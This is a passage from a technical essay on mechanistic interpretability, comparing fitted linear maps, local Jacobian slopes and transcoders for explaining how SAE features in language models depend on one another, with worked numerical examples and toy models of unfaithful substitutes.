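For the same proportional mistake, a feature with activations ten times larger has a hundred times the squared error, so the outlier features may fail partly because their activations are large. Rare features have an advantage. If a feature takes the value 2 on one token in 10,000 and is otherwise zero, predicting zero everywhere gives a mean squared error of 0.0004 before any scaling. This is within 0.001 of a perfect prediction, so the feature counts as linear whatever function produces it, much as tiny slopes count as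 accurate in the scatter plots of Farnik and colleagues.

The difference also doesn't measure how well either fitted function predicts the feature. If the linear map leaves 60% of a feature's variance unexplained and the small MLP leaves 59%, the difference is small but neither function describes the feature well. The share of each feature's variance that the linear map explains would be more informative and would let us compare common features with rare ones.

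### Former, old and young

To get a map that people can read, Riggs and colleagues kept only the features that had passed and retrained W with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes most of them to zero. One downstream feature in layer 1 then has a short formula:

y = 0.26·former + 0.23·old + 0.10·young

Each word stands for an upstream feature that responds strongly to that token. On one example, the "former" feature has an activation of 9.4, so it contributes about 2.4 to the prediction. The downstream feature responds to all three words, about half as strongly to "young" as to the other two, which roughly matches the weights. The post describes the formula as a weighted logical OR. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues also find in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that some features are close to Boolean combinations of features in the previous layer.

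I find this example convincing as a description of when the feature is active, but it contains little evidence about how the effects combine. A token can be "former", "old" or "young", but not two of them, so the three upstream features should rarely be active together. A sum, a maximum and a function that levels off after the first input would all fit such data about equally well. The formula therefore assumes additivity. The weights also aren't estimates of local slopes, because the penalty shrinks them.

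A second example has a negative weight:

y = 0.68·f₃₀₂₁ − 0.21·f₇₂₉

Feature 3021 responds to words like "said", and feature 729 responds to them shortly after a quotation. The downstream feature is active on "said" when no quotation precedes it, so the post interprets the formula as "A and not B". But the formula only reaches zero if feature 729 is more than three times as active as feature 3021. With both at 5, it gives 2.35. The post also notes that feature 3021's strong activations almost all occur away from quotations, so the upstream dictionary already encodes much of the "not".

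### A fit is not an intervention

Riggs and colleagues state that their work is correlational and that they hope to find causal connections later, through gradients or interventions. Regression weights can differ widely from causal effects because the true downstream activations come from the model's full residual stream, while the regression uses only the part that the upstream dictionary captures. Suppose the MLP responds to a concept that the dictionary misses, and some upstream feature is usually active alongside it. Regression gives that feature a positive weight because it helps predict the downstream activations, even if its local slope is zero and ablating it would change nothing.

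An experiment in the post's appendix suggests that this problem occurs in practice. In the same analysis applied to attention instead of an MLP, a linear map could apparently predict many features from the upstream features on the current token, even though attention also uses earlier tokens, which were not inputs to the map. Attention may contribute little to those features, but the fit may also rely on correlations between the current token and earlier ones, or the unscaled errors may be small because the features are rare.

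A reader of the post asked for several measurements that it doesn't report:

- how many features are active per token in each SAE and in the linear model's predictions
- how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's or the linear map's output replaces the real one
- how many tokens went into the error estimates, and whether these were separate from the training data
- what the linear map predicts on particular inputs, ideally ones where the model needs the MLP to get the right answer

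I think the second omission is the most important. A map could predict 99% of features well and still ruin the model's output if the remaining 1% matter most, and the layer 5 outlier shows how uneven the errors are. The post describes its experiments as quick, with many arbitrary choices, so its percentages are best taken as a reason for further study.

*Activation Transport Operators* (2025) adds a causal test to a similar method. It fits linear maps from the residual stream at an earlier layer to the direction of an SAE feature at a later one. To test a map, the researchers ablate the earlier activation and inject the map's reconstruction at the later layer. They take a poor fit as a sign that later nonlinear computation created the feature. But each map uses only activations from the same token position, so it could also fit poorly when attention copies the feature from another token.

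### A good line through a ReLU

Even with perfect data and no missing features, a good linear fit can have a slope that the function doesn't have at any point. For example, if x has a standard normal distribution, the best-fitting line for ReLU(x) is 0.40 + 0.5x, which explains about 73% of the variance. But the local slope of ReLU(x) is 0 for every negative x and 1 for every positive x.

The 73% follows from a formula in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026). For two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, the average product of their ReLU outputs is

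1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + smaller terms

At ρ = 1 the two inputs are identical, so the terms add up to the average of ReLU(x)², which is 1/2. Subtracting the first term, the squared mean, leaves a variance of about 0.341. The second term, 0.25, is the variance a line explains, or 73% of the total. The third, about 0.080, is the additional variance a quadratic explains, which raises the share explained to 97%.

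| x | ReLU(x) | Local slope | Best line | Best quadratic | Slope of the quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.30 |

At x = −2, the quadratic nearly equals the ReLU, but it slopes downwards while the ReLU is flat. So a fit can explain 97% of the variance and still have a slope with the wrong sign at some inputs.

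Whether the local slope or the fitted line is more useful depends on the change in x. If x falls from 2 to 0, the local slope at the start correctly predicts a drop of 2, while the line predicts a drop of only 1. If x rises from −1 to 1, the local slope at the start predicts no change, while the line correctly predicts a rise of 1.

### When the fitted slope is the average slope

The line's slope of 0.5 is also the average of the local slopes, since x is positive half of the time. For Gaussian inputs, the best linear fit always equals the average Jacobian if the function has no jumps. With one standard normal input, the slope of the best line is the average of x·f(x). The normal density p satisfies p'(x) = −x·p(x), so integrating by parts shows that this slope equals the average of f'(x).

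Belrose and Rigg give the two ingredients of the general version. The coefficients of the best linear fit are Cov(x)⁻¹Cov(x, f(x)). Stein's lemma, the many-variable form of the integration by parts, makes Cov(x, f(x)) equal to Cov(x) times the average gradient, and the two covariance matrices cancel. Applied to the raw score of a downstream feature, with Gaussian upstream activations, this gives

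fitted weight = Σ uₗ E[φ'(zₗ)] vₗ

where E is the average over inputs. It is the formula for the local slope with each neuron's φ' replaced by its average. The Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over prompts, would likewise be the best linear map if its inputs were Gaussian.

The condition about jumps matters for JumpReLU features. With standard normal x and a cut-off at 1, the function has slope 1 on the 16% of inputs above the cut-off and 0 elsewhere, so the average slope is 0.16. The best-fitting line has slope 0.40. Regression accounts for the jump because it uses inputs on both sides of the cut-off, but local derivatives don't reflect it, however many are averaged.

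SAE activations also break the Gaussian assumption badly. They are never negative, and each is zero on most tokens. Suppose an upstream activation a is 0 on 90% of tokens and 3 on the rest, and y = ReLU(a − 2), so y is 0 or 1. There are now three reasonable answers to how strongly a affects y:

| Measure | Value | Forecast drop when a goes from 3 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average local slope over all tokens | 0.1 | 0.3 |
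| Slope of the best line | 0.33 | 1 |
| Local slope where a is active | 1 | 3 |

Ablation causes a true drop of 1. The regression predicts this exactly, while the local slope predicts a drop of 3. The regression line also explains all of the variance, because the data contain only two points. It does not capture the threshold, so at a = 1.5 it would predict 0.5 when the true value is 0. Real activations take many values, which would reveal some of the bend.

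*preliminary results on building graphs from saes* builds a graph of features from their correlations. This method would find true conditional dependence between Gaussian variables, but the post lists as a limitation that SAE activations aren't Gaussian.

Even without Gaussian inputs, the fitted weight equals the average of an upstream feature's slopes over contexts if the feature's response curves are all straight and its activation is independent of the other upstream features. Farnik and colleagues found mostly straight curves, so independence is the more doubtful condition. In the earlier product y = a·b, suppose b equals 5 on every token where a is active. Then y = 5a throughout the dataset and a linear fit is perfect, although removing b would make the output zero. If the data instead include tokens where a is active and b is absent, the fit gets worse, which can alert a researcher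 to an interaction that a sweep on a single token would miss.

### How much of a whole layer a simple map captures

Researchers can also fit a linear map to the MLP's whole output vector, which avoids dictionaries and their cut-offs. Balogh fitted a linear map to each MLP layer on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, replaced the layer with the map, and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The table gives the layers with the smallest and largest rises among those tested.

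| Model | Cheapest layer | Costliest layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513% |

Replacing any one MLP layer of GPT-2 Large with a linear map does little harm, but replacing the first layer of Pythia-2.8B ruins the model's performance. Some of the damage may come from the fit itself, since 10,000 tokens are few for a map with 2,560 inputs. But the Pythia results contrast sharply with the straight response curves that Farnik and colleagues found in the same model family. The difference may well arise because slopes vary between contexts, so that no single map suits them all. It can't come from a downstream cut-off, because this experiment has none.

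The averages also obscure large increases in loss on a minority of tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raises the median token's loss by only 0.003, but for one token in 20 it raises the loss by at least 0.45, which cuts the probability of the correct next token by more than a third. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity and checked them on other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared there, 31.5% still needed it, and for 26.8% the linear map now did better than the MLP. Whether a token needs the nonlinearity evidently depends much more on the context than on the token itself, but even the best classifiers predicted this from context only modestly better than chance.

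Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fitted linear maps to whole transformer blocks, including attention. In GPT-2, the maps explain about 95% of the variance in what each block adds to the residual stream. In Mistral 7B, they explain 17% in the first block, 58% in the middle and 93% in the last. Mistral's MLPs are gated, and gating is expected to make slopes less constant. This could explain the low early figures, but attention could be the cause instead.

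A linear map that explains most of the variance can still miss most of what later layers use. In GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions contain 90% of the residual stream's variance after block 3. When Salfati kept only the eight largest dimensions in blocks 3 to 8, about 95% of the variance survived but perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. A fitted map also depends on the inputs used to fit it. After five blocks in a row had been replaced, the variance explained had fallen from 94% to 60%, partly because each replaced block changed the inputs to the next. Ablating a feature also changes a layer's inputs, so a fitted map isn't necessarily more reliable than a local slope for predicting the ablation's effect.

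Quadratic maps should do better, since most of what a linear fit misses in a ReLU is quadratic. Belrose and Rigg derive the best linear and quadratic approximations of an MLP or gated layer directly from its weights, assuming Gaussian inputs. In their digit classifier, the linear approximation's error rose sharply between about 500 and 4,000 training steps while the quadratic approximation's error hardly changed, so the network seems to have learned mainly quadratic structure in that period. The linear fit still captured directions that the network relied on, since removing the fit's four most important directions from the images cut the network's accuracy to below 50%.

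Size is the obstacle to doing this for language models, which Belrose and Rigg leave to future work. Even a 784-pixel image has 307,720 quadratic terms. The exact solution for their realistic input distribution already required too much computation, so they started from a simpler solution and trained its coefficients further.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) add an affine function of the layer's input to the output of a transcoder, the sparse substitute for an MLP. The resulting skip transcoder reconstructs the layer's output more accurately than an ordinary transcoder, and its features are just as interpretable. The affine part has the same slope on every input, so all the variation in the skip transcoder's slopes comes from its sparse features. The gain in accuracy doesn't show how much of the layer is linear, because an ordinary transcoder's features can already approximate part of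 a linear map. To measure that, a researcher would have to fit the affine function alone.

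## Transcoders, which are linear between thresholds

Transcoders are a compromise between a fitted linear map and a local slope. Researchers fit both transcoders and linear maps over a whole dataset, but a transcoder's slopes can still change from token to token. These changes are much easier to track than those in the original layer.

### A layer rebuilt from sparse ReLU units

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define a transcoder by two equations:

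z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the vector entering the MLP layer. This is a plain MLP with a ReLU, but much wider than the layer it replaces. Each hidden unit k has an encoder vector eₖ, which determines how active the unit is, and a decoder vector dₖ, which the unit adds to the output in proportion to its activation zₖ. These units are the transcoder's features.

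Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zₖ

The first term pulls the transcoder's output towards the layer's output, and the second keeps most units inactive. An SAE has almost the same loss, but its target is its own input. Dunefsky and colleagues use 32 units per dimension of the model, so the transcoder for each layer of GPT-2 small has 24,576. Few are active at once. In one of their transcoders for Pythia-410M, an average of 44 units are active per token.

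Now put the transcoder between an upstream and a downstream SAE feature, in place of the MLP. When the upstream activation a rises by 1, the raw score of unit k rises by vₖ, and each unit of zₖ adds uₖ to the downstream raw score. The slope formula for the MLP had a factor φ' for every neuron. For a ReLU that factor is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which leaves

Jᵢⱼ = Σ uₖvₖ, summed over the active units

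The products uₖvₖ depend only on weights. Context can change the slope only by changing which units are on.

An invented example has three units. The first is always on and has a product of 0.4. The second has a product of 0.3 and is on only when another feature, b, is active. The third has a product of −0.2 and switches on when a passes 2.

| Context | Slope for a below 2 | Slope for a above 2 | True drop in raw score when a goes from 3 to 0 | Forecast from the slope at a = 3 |
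|---|---|---|---|---|
| b inactive | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| b active | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

A transcoder can still have interactions and bent response curves, but both arise only when a unit crosses its threshold. A unit with raw score rₖ reaches its threshold when a changes by −rₖ/vₖ, so a researcher who has the weights and the raw scores on one token can draw the transcoder's entire response curve without another intervention.

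### The weight between units in different layers

Circuit researchers usually skip the SAEs and connect the units of one layer's transcoder directly to those of a later layer. The derivation starts from the later unit's raw score, which is eᵢ·x plus a bias. The vector x comes from the residual stream, which is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote to it. An earlier transcoder wrote Σ zⱼdⱼ, so its contribution splits into one term per unit, and the term for unit j is

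zⱼ × (dⱼ · eᵢ)

The first factor is the source's activation on this token, and the second is a fixed weight between the two units. A slope through the original MLP has no such fixed factor.

Dunefsky and colleagues ignore the target unit's ReLU on the condition that the unit is active. As with any ReLU feature, an attribution can exceed the drop in the target's activation from ablating the source, and a source can raise an inactive target's pre-activation without changing its activation.

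LayerNorm and attention also need approximations. Dunefsky and colleagues treat LayerNorm as multiplication by a constant that they estimate for each token, so the "fixed" weight is multiplied by a scale that varies between tokens. The scale is the same for every direct input to a given target on a given token, so it doesn't change their ranking. For connections that pass through an attention head, they put the head's weight matrix between the decoder and the encoder and multiply the result by the attention score, which they also hold at its observed value.

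Because raw scores are additive, there are functions that no unit can compute in one step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a unit that should detect when two digits add up to 5, so it must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If each digit contributes separately to the raw score, the scores for these two pairs have the same total as the scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So if both correct pairs are above the threshold, at least one of the wrong pairs is too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they find intermediate units that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and later units combine these into sums. An interaction between two features therefore appears in a graph of transcoder units as an extra node with a threshold.

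### Polish surnames

Dunefsky and colleagues use a hypothetical case to explain why they want fixed weights. A researcher studies a feature after an MLP layer and finds, by intervening on one input, that an upstream feature for Polish surnames is important for activating it. From that input alone, the researcher can't tell whether English surnames might activate the same downstream feature on other inputs, or whether the Polish-surname feature is sometimes active when the downstream feature isn't.

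Fixed weights help most with the first. The researcher can take the dot product of the target's encoder with the decoder of every earlier unit, active or not, and sort the results. A case close to the hypothetical one came up in GPT-2 small. Without looking at the text, the team traced what activated a unit on a prompt that turned out to contain the citation "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". One contributor was a unit in layer 6. Its largest fixed weights from layer 0 included those from a unit for Eastern European surname endings, such as "kowski" and "chenko", and a unit for English surnames, such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". The team concluded that the layer 6 unit responds to surnames in general, which they couldn't have learned from the slopes of the units active on that prompt.

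To label the transcoder units in layer 0, the team took the dot product of each unit's encoder vector with every token's embedding. For one unit, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The MLP linearization case studies ranked tokens in a similar way, but had to use a gradient computed on one example. Transcoders don't need an example because a unit's encoder vector is the gradient of its raw score on every input, apart from LayerNorm's scale.

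The second question is harder. Units with negative weights to the target could switch it off, and the bias shows how much input the target needs to become active. But whether those units are ever active alongside a Polish surname depends on the text, so it can't be determined from the weights alone.

The team did nine such blind studies on randomly chosen units in layer 8, working out what each unit responded to before reading any of its examples. They graded five as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One of the five successes was a correct guess that the unit was largely uninterpretable. One of the failures repeated the surname problem. The team decided that a unit responded to biology as a subject of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. Fixed weights make it possible to check whether a conclusion is too narrow, but researchers can still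 miss the error.

### How well the substitute matches the model

All of this algebra is exact for the transcoder. It describes the model only as far as the transcoder behaves like the MLP.

In their main test, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced one MLP layer with its transcoder and measured the model's average next-token loss on 3.2 million tokens. They did the same with SAEs trained on the MLP's output. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better at a given level of sparsity. However, they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they found transcoder units about as interpretable as features from an SAE on the MLP's input (41 of 50 against 38 of 50).

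The loss test is not very demanding, though. The plots from Dunefsky and colleagues include the loss of the original model and the loss when the layer's output is replaced by its average, and each plot covers only about 0.1 nats. A rise of 0.1 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 10%. If replacing the output with a constant raises the loss this little, a transcoder can score well and still miss much of what the layer does.

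A single case study shows what such a miss can look like. One unit in layer 8 of GPT-2 small responds to "caught", much more strongly when the word is a participle. The team compared the unit's activation in the original model with its activation when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs. For the semicolon unit, they also compared two versions of a citation, one with a comma after the author's name and one without.

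| Prompt | Original model | Earlier MLPs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| "He was caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| "He caught the ball" | 0.81 | 9.00 |
| "(Leisman, 1976;" | 12.48 | 4.86 |
| "(Leisman 1976;" | 12.13 | 4.91 |

The transcoders kept only about 39% of the difference between the two uses of "caught". On the citations, the comma correctly made no difference, but the activation fell by about 60%. With a downstream cut-off anywhere between 5 and 12, the unit would be on in the model and off in the substitute. These are only four prompts, and errors from eight transcoders add up in each, so the results show that large errors are possible but don't reliably estimate their typical size.

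The team also revisited a known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They kept only the k units of the layer 10 transcoder whose activations varied most across such prompts, and compared this with keeping only the k most variable neurons. For k below 24, the transcoder units performed better. Adding the 24th unit sharply reduced performance, because it raised the scores of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't recover the original model's performance.

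### Keeping a whole prompt linear

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, whose JumpReLU units each read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the paths in a circuit graph, since one unit can replace a chain of similar units in successive layers. When cross-layer transcoders alone replace all the MLPs of an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matches the original model's on only about half of the prompts in a test set that excludes easy predictions.

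To study one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and the denominators in the normalisation layers, and add a constant error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The only nonlinear steps left are the units' own thresholds. Every unit's raw score is then a sum of contributions from earlier units, token embeddings and error terms, so the edge weights in their graphs are well defined. The local replacement model also reproduces the original's output on the prompt exactly. As with the detached Jacobian, the construction guarantees this match, so it is no evidence about other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away.

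Freezing attention leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. On a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", their graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but omits why the model attended to that token, which is the more interesting part. In their multiple-choice example, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Anthropic, explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

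### Whether a push spreads in the same way

A substitute that matches the model's outputs may still respond differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by applying the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model, then comparing the changes downstream. One layer after the intervention, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4.

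These figures are decent but not impressive. With a cosine of 0.8, even the best rescaling would leave 36% of the squared change unexplained (1 − 0.8²), so most of the error comes from the direction of the response. If the error is normalised by the true change, 0.4 corresponds to about 0.63 on the scale that Li used for TopK SAEs. On that scale, taking slopes from the model itself and then redoing the TopK selection gave errors of 0.12 or less across one block on two SAE pairs. The comparison is rough because the models and interventions differ, but it suggests that fixed weights predict the response on any given token less accurately than slopes taken from the model.

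As errors grow over several layers, the direction of the response becomes gradually less accurate, and its size can be very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the frozen normalization denominators, which stay fixed when a perturbation changes the length of the residual stream vector.

Larger dictionaries made the sizes of the responses to perturbations worse, and perhaps their directions slightly worse too. This is troubling because larger dictionaries reconstruct the layers' outputs better, and reconstruction error is the usual measure of a transcoder's quality.

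The interventions in their case studies mostly agree with the graphs, but these are easier tests. Each intervention usually changes a group of related features together, often to the opposite of their original values, over the range of layers where the effect on the output is largest. The test is whether other groups move in the expected direction. Attention patterns are also kept fixed, so neither the graphs nor the interventions include effects through changes in those patterns. The results are reasonable evidence for the broad outline of a circuit, but they provide little evidence about whether a particular edge has the right weight.

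### Large weights that never matter

Fixed weights have their own problem, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. Millions of units share one residual stream, which has at most a few thousand perpendicular directions, so nearly every pair of units has a nonzero dot product, and some of these can be large by chance. If 24,576 decoder vectors of length 1 pointed in random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, their dot products with a given encoder vector of length 1 would typically be about 0.04, and the largest would be about 0.15. A large weight between two units has no effect on the model's behavior if they are never active on the same prompt. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections of a unit that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games.

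They correct for this with a measure that takes into account how often the units are active together:

corrected weight = fixed weight × E[z_source z_target] / E[z_target]

The fraction is the source's average activation, counting tokens more when the target is more active. If the target has activations of 1 and 3 on two tokens, and the source has 0 and 4, the fraction is (0 + 12)/4 = 3. Multiplying by it turns a fixed weight of 0.2 into 0.6, while a weight of 2 between the target and a unit that is never active with it becomes zero. For the unit about games, this multiplication put many more interpretable connections at the top of the ranking.

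The correction also makes the ranking of connections depend heavily on the dataset, which fixed weights were supposed to avoid. Some very small weights rank among the strongest connections because their units are so often active together. A bigger problem is that the correction gives zero weight to inhibitory connections that reliably keep their targets off, because the source and target are never active together.

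This kind of inhibition occurs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. A graph that shows only active features omits the suppressed ones. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. They suggest searching more generally for inactive features that are one ablation away from being active. On a response curve, these features are just below their cut-off.

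Another remedy is to study a narrow domain. Most of the fixed weights between units made sense when the analysis included only units active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, also use fixed weights to describe units automatically, but are more cautious about them. They keep only connections at least three standard deviations from the average for links between units. Even these don't always hold across contexts, so they in effect treat each weight as a hypothesis about when the target unit will be active. They test it by running the model on each candidate token and discarding the token if the unit stays below its threshold.

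### Attributions on a fixed selection

The condition that the target is active is stricter when a transcoder uses TopK. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies how image models recognise abstract concepts, such as how a picture of fire can lead to "angry". Its transcoders keep the 1,024 most active of 49,152 units. The paper derives the same product of source activation and fixed weight, and states that it holds only for the units selected on the analysed input. Ablating a source can change which units are selected, as Li found it often did with TopK SAEs.

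Ding and colleagues report a close match on their icons. Replacing all 12 MLPs of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, with transcoders lowers its accuracy only from 74.3% to 72.9%. But its top answer changes on 9.8% of images, and most of these changes cancel out in the accuracy.

### Gated layers

GPT-2 and Pythia both have plain MLPs. *Gemma Scope* found the opposite ranking on Gemma 2, whose MLPs are gated. At the same sparsity, transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP's output did.

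Gating is a plausible cause. A transcoder has to imitate the layer's computation, while an SAE only has to reconstruct its output. In a gated layer, one feature can rescale another's slope continuously, which ReLU units can only approximate in steps. To approximate y = a·b, a transcoder needs some units that switch on at low values of b and others that switch on at higher values, each adding a little to the slope in a. Slopes in plain GELU layers also vary continuously, but over a narrower range, so fewer steps may be enough. However, *Gemma Scope* also differs from the work of Dunefsky and colleagues in its model family, training method and use of JumpReLU, and any of these could have changed the ranking.

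Later results are inconclusive. Golimblevskaia and colleagues apply their method to GPT-2 and to two gated models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For units that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, they find that descriptions based on weights match or exceed those from existing methods. Fixed weights in gated models are therefore good enough to identify simple units, but gating should cause the most error in units that depend on context. Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for their 18-layer model, but the two models differ in size and training, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of MLP. A fair test would be to train transcoders in the same way on two models that differ only in their gates, and compare how well each transcoder predicts the effect of an intervention.

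## Toy models where the true mechanism is known

A transcoder, trained as a substitute for a layer, can reproduce the layer's outputs well and still respond wrongly when someone changes the input. The reason is hard to find in a language model because nobody knows the layer's true mechanism. Researchers have therefore trained such substitutes on small networks whose mechanism they chose themselves, to test whether the substitute computes its outputs in the same way as the original. This property is called mechanistic faithfulness.

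### Right outputs, wrong slopes

Training compares outputs only at the inputs in the dataset. A slope depends on how the output changes between neighbouring inputs, so the data constrain it only if they contain such neighbours. If an input occurs very often but nothing close to it ever occurs, a substitute can have any slopes there without raising its training error.

Take an invented layer that computes y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂). In the training data, either one input lies between 0 and 1 while the other is zero, or both are exactly 1. The substitute has three units:

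- u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), which adds to y₁
- u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁), which adds to y₂
- u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which adds to both

| Input (x₁, x₂) | In the training data | Layer's output | Substitute's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | Yes | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| (1, 0) | Yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | Yes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0.5) | No | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | No | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

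The substitute makes no errors on the training data. It is also sparser than the layer, because at (1, 1) only u₃ is active, whereas the layer uses two neurons. Training with a sparsity penalty can therefore favour it over an exact copy.

At (1, 1), all four slopes of the substitute are 1. In the layer, the slopes from x₁ to y₂ and from x₂ to y₁ are zero, so a circuit graph built on the substitute would contain two connections that the layer doesn't have. Ablation wouldn't expose them, because setting x₂ to zero changes the input to (1, 0), which is in the training data, and the substitute is correct there. Only a partial change, such as halving x₂, reveals the mistake.

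### A repeated data point

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, shows that ordinary training can produce this failure. It uses a layer that computes the absolute value of each input, yᵢ = |xᵢ|. Two ReLU neurons per input do this exactly, as ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). Each input in the training data was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data recovered the true units almost exactly.

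Olah then made about 5% of the training examples identical. The repeated point p has a 1 in its first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an additional unit, which Olah calls a datapoint feature:

p · ReLU(λp·x − b)

This unit detects p and outputs p, although the original layer does nothing special with p. The units for the first three inputs also rotated so that they no longer activate on p, much like u₁ and u₂ in the invented example.

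To output exactly p on its own, the unit needs 3λ − b = 1. If it also has to stay off when only two of the three inputs are 1, then 2λ − b ≤ 0, so λ ≥ 1. All nine slopes between the first three inputs and the first three outputs are then at least 1, but the true values of six of them are zero.

Olah measured memorisation by comparing a unit's output on p along the direction of p with its largest output on any of the three coordinates. A unit that outputs 1 on all three coordinates scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73, while an ordinary unit for one input scores zero. Olah calls the measure crude, but it was enough to scan over different settings. Datapoint features formed only with both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and the product of the two strengths determined whether they formed.

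Olah describes the note as "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like early experiments shared at a lab meeting, with low confidence in every claim. A datapoint feature is also not always a mistake, because language models probably memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder would need units for them.

### Training on the slopes as well

Olah's proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty on the difference between the two tables of slopes:

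‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The full penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's. Computing both Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies each by a random vector v and penalises ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖² instead. The average of this quantity over many random vectors is proportional to the full penalty.

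In the invented example, the tables at (1, 1) differ by 1 in two entries, so the full penalty is 2. With v = (1, −1), the layer's output changes at the rate (1, −1) and the substitute's doesn't change, so the squared difference is 2. With v = (1, 1), the rates are (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the squared difference is again 2.

In the absolute-value model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, but the transcoder's units for the three inputs in p remained slightly rotated.

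It also has a loophole, which Olah compares to gradient masking in research on adversarial attacks. A unit with large weights and a very negative bias can be barely active, and so add little to the sparsity penalty, while contributing a large slope. In the invented example, two such units are enough to exploit the loophole: ReLU(x₂ − 0.99), subtracted from y₁, and ReLU(x₁ − 0.99), subtracted from y₂. At (1, 1) each has an activation of only 0.01, so the output is (0.99, 0.99), but all four slopes are now exactly right. If x₂ then falls to 0.5, the substitute gives (0.5, 0.49) instead of the correct (1, 0.5), so its prediction is hardly better than before.

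Olah reduced this problem with a tanh penalty, which is closer to counting active units than to summing their activations. The note also suggests penalising the size of each unit's contribution to the Jacobian.

Even without the loophole, matching the Jacobian perfectly may be undesirable. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones for whatever else those neurons do. A substitute that reproduced the small ones would copy interference between features.

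### How far a matched slope reaches

The change in a continuous function between two inputs is the integral of its slope along the path between them. A substitute whose slopes are right along the whole path of an intervention therefore predicts the change correctly. If its Jacobian differs from the original's by at most δ at every point on a path of length h, the predicted change is off by at most δh. For example, if δ = 0.1 and a feature's activation falls by 2.5 along a direction of length 1, the error is at most 0.25.

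Jacobian matching enforces agreement only on average over the data points. For a ReLU substitute, agreement at one point extends only until some unit crosses its threshold. In the example with the two extra units, this happens after a change of 0.01. With JumpReLU units, a jump can also change the output without affecting the slope on either side. Large ablations often produce inputs unlike any in the data, where neither outputs nor slopes were matched.

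Matching slopes should still help in practice, because each data point then constrains the function in every direction around it. Where many data points lie close together, their slopes also constrain the function between them. Slopes add the most information at an isolated point like p, but they constrain the function only near that point.

### Two steps rewritten as one

Olah notes that a single-layer transcoder can diverge only so far from the original layer, because it has to reproduce the true activations after one nonlinear step. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained because its units can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the effect of this looser constraint in a hand-built network with two MLP layers.

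The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

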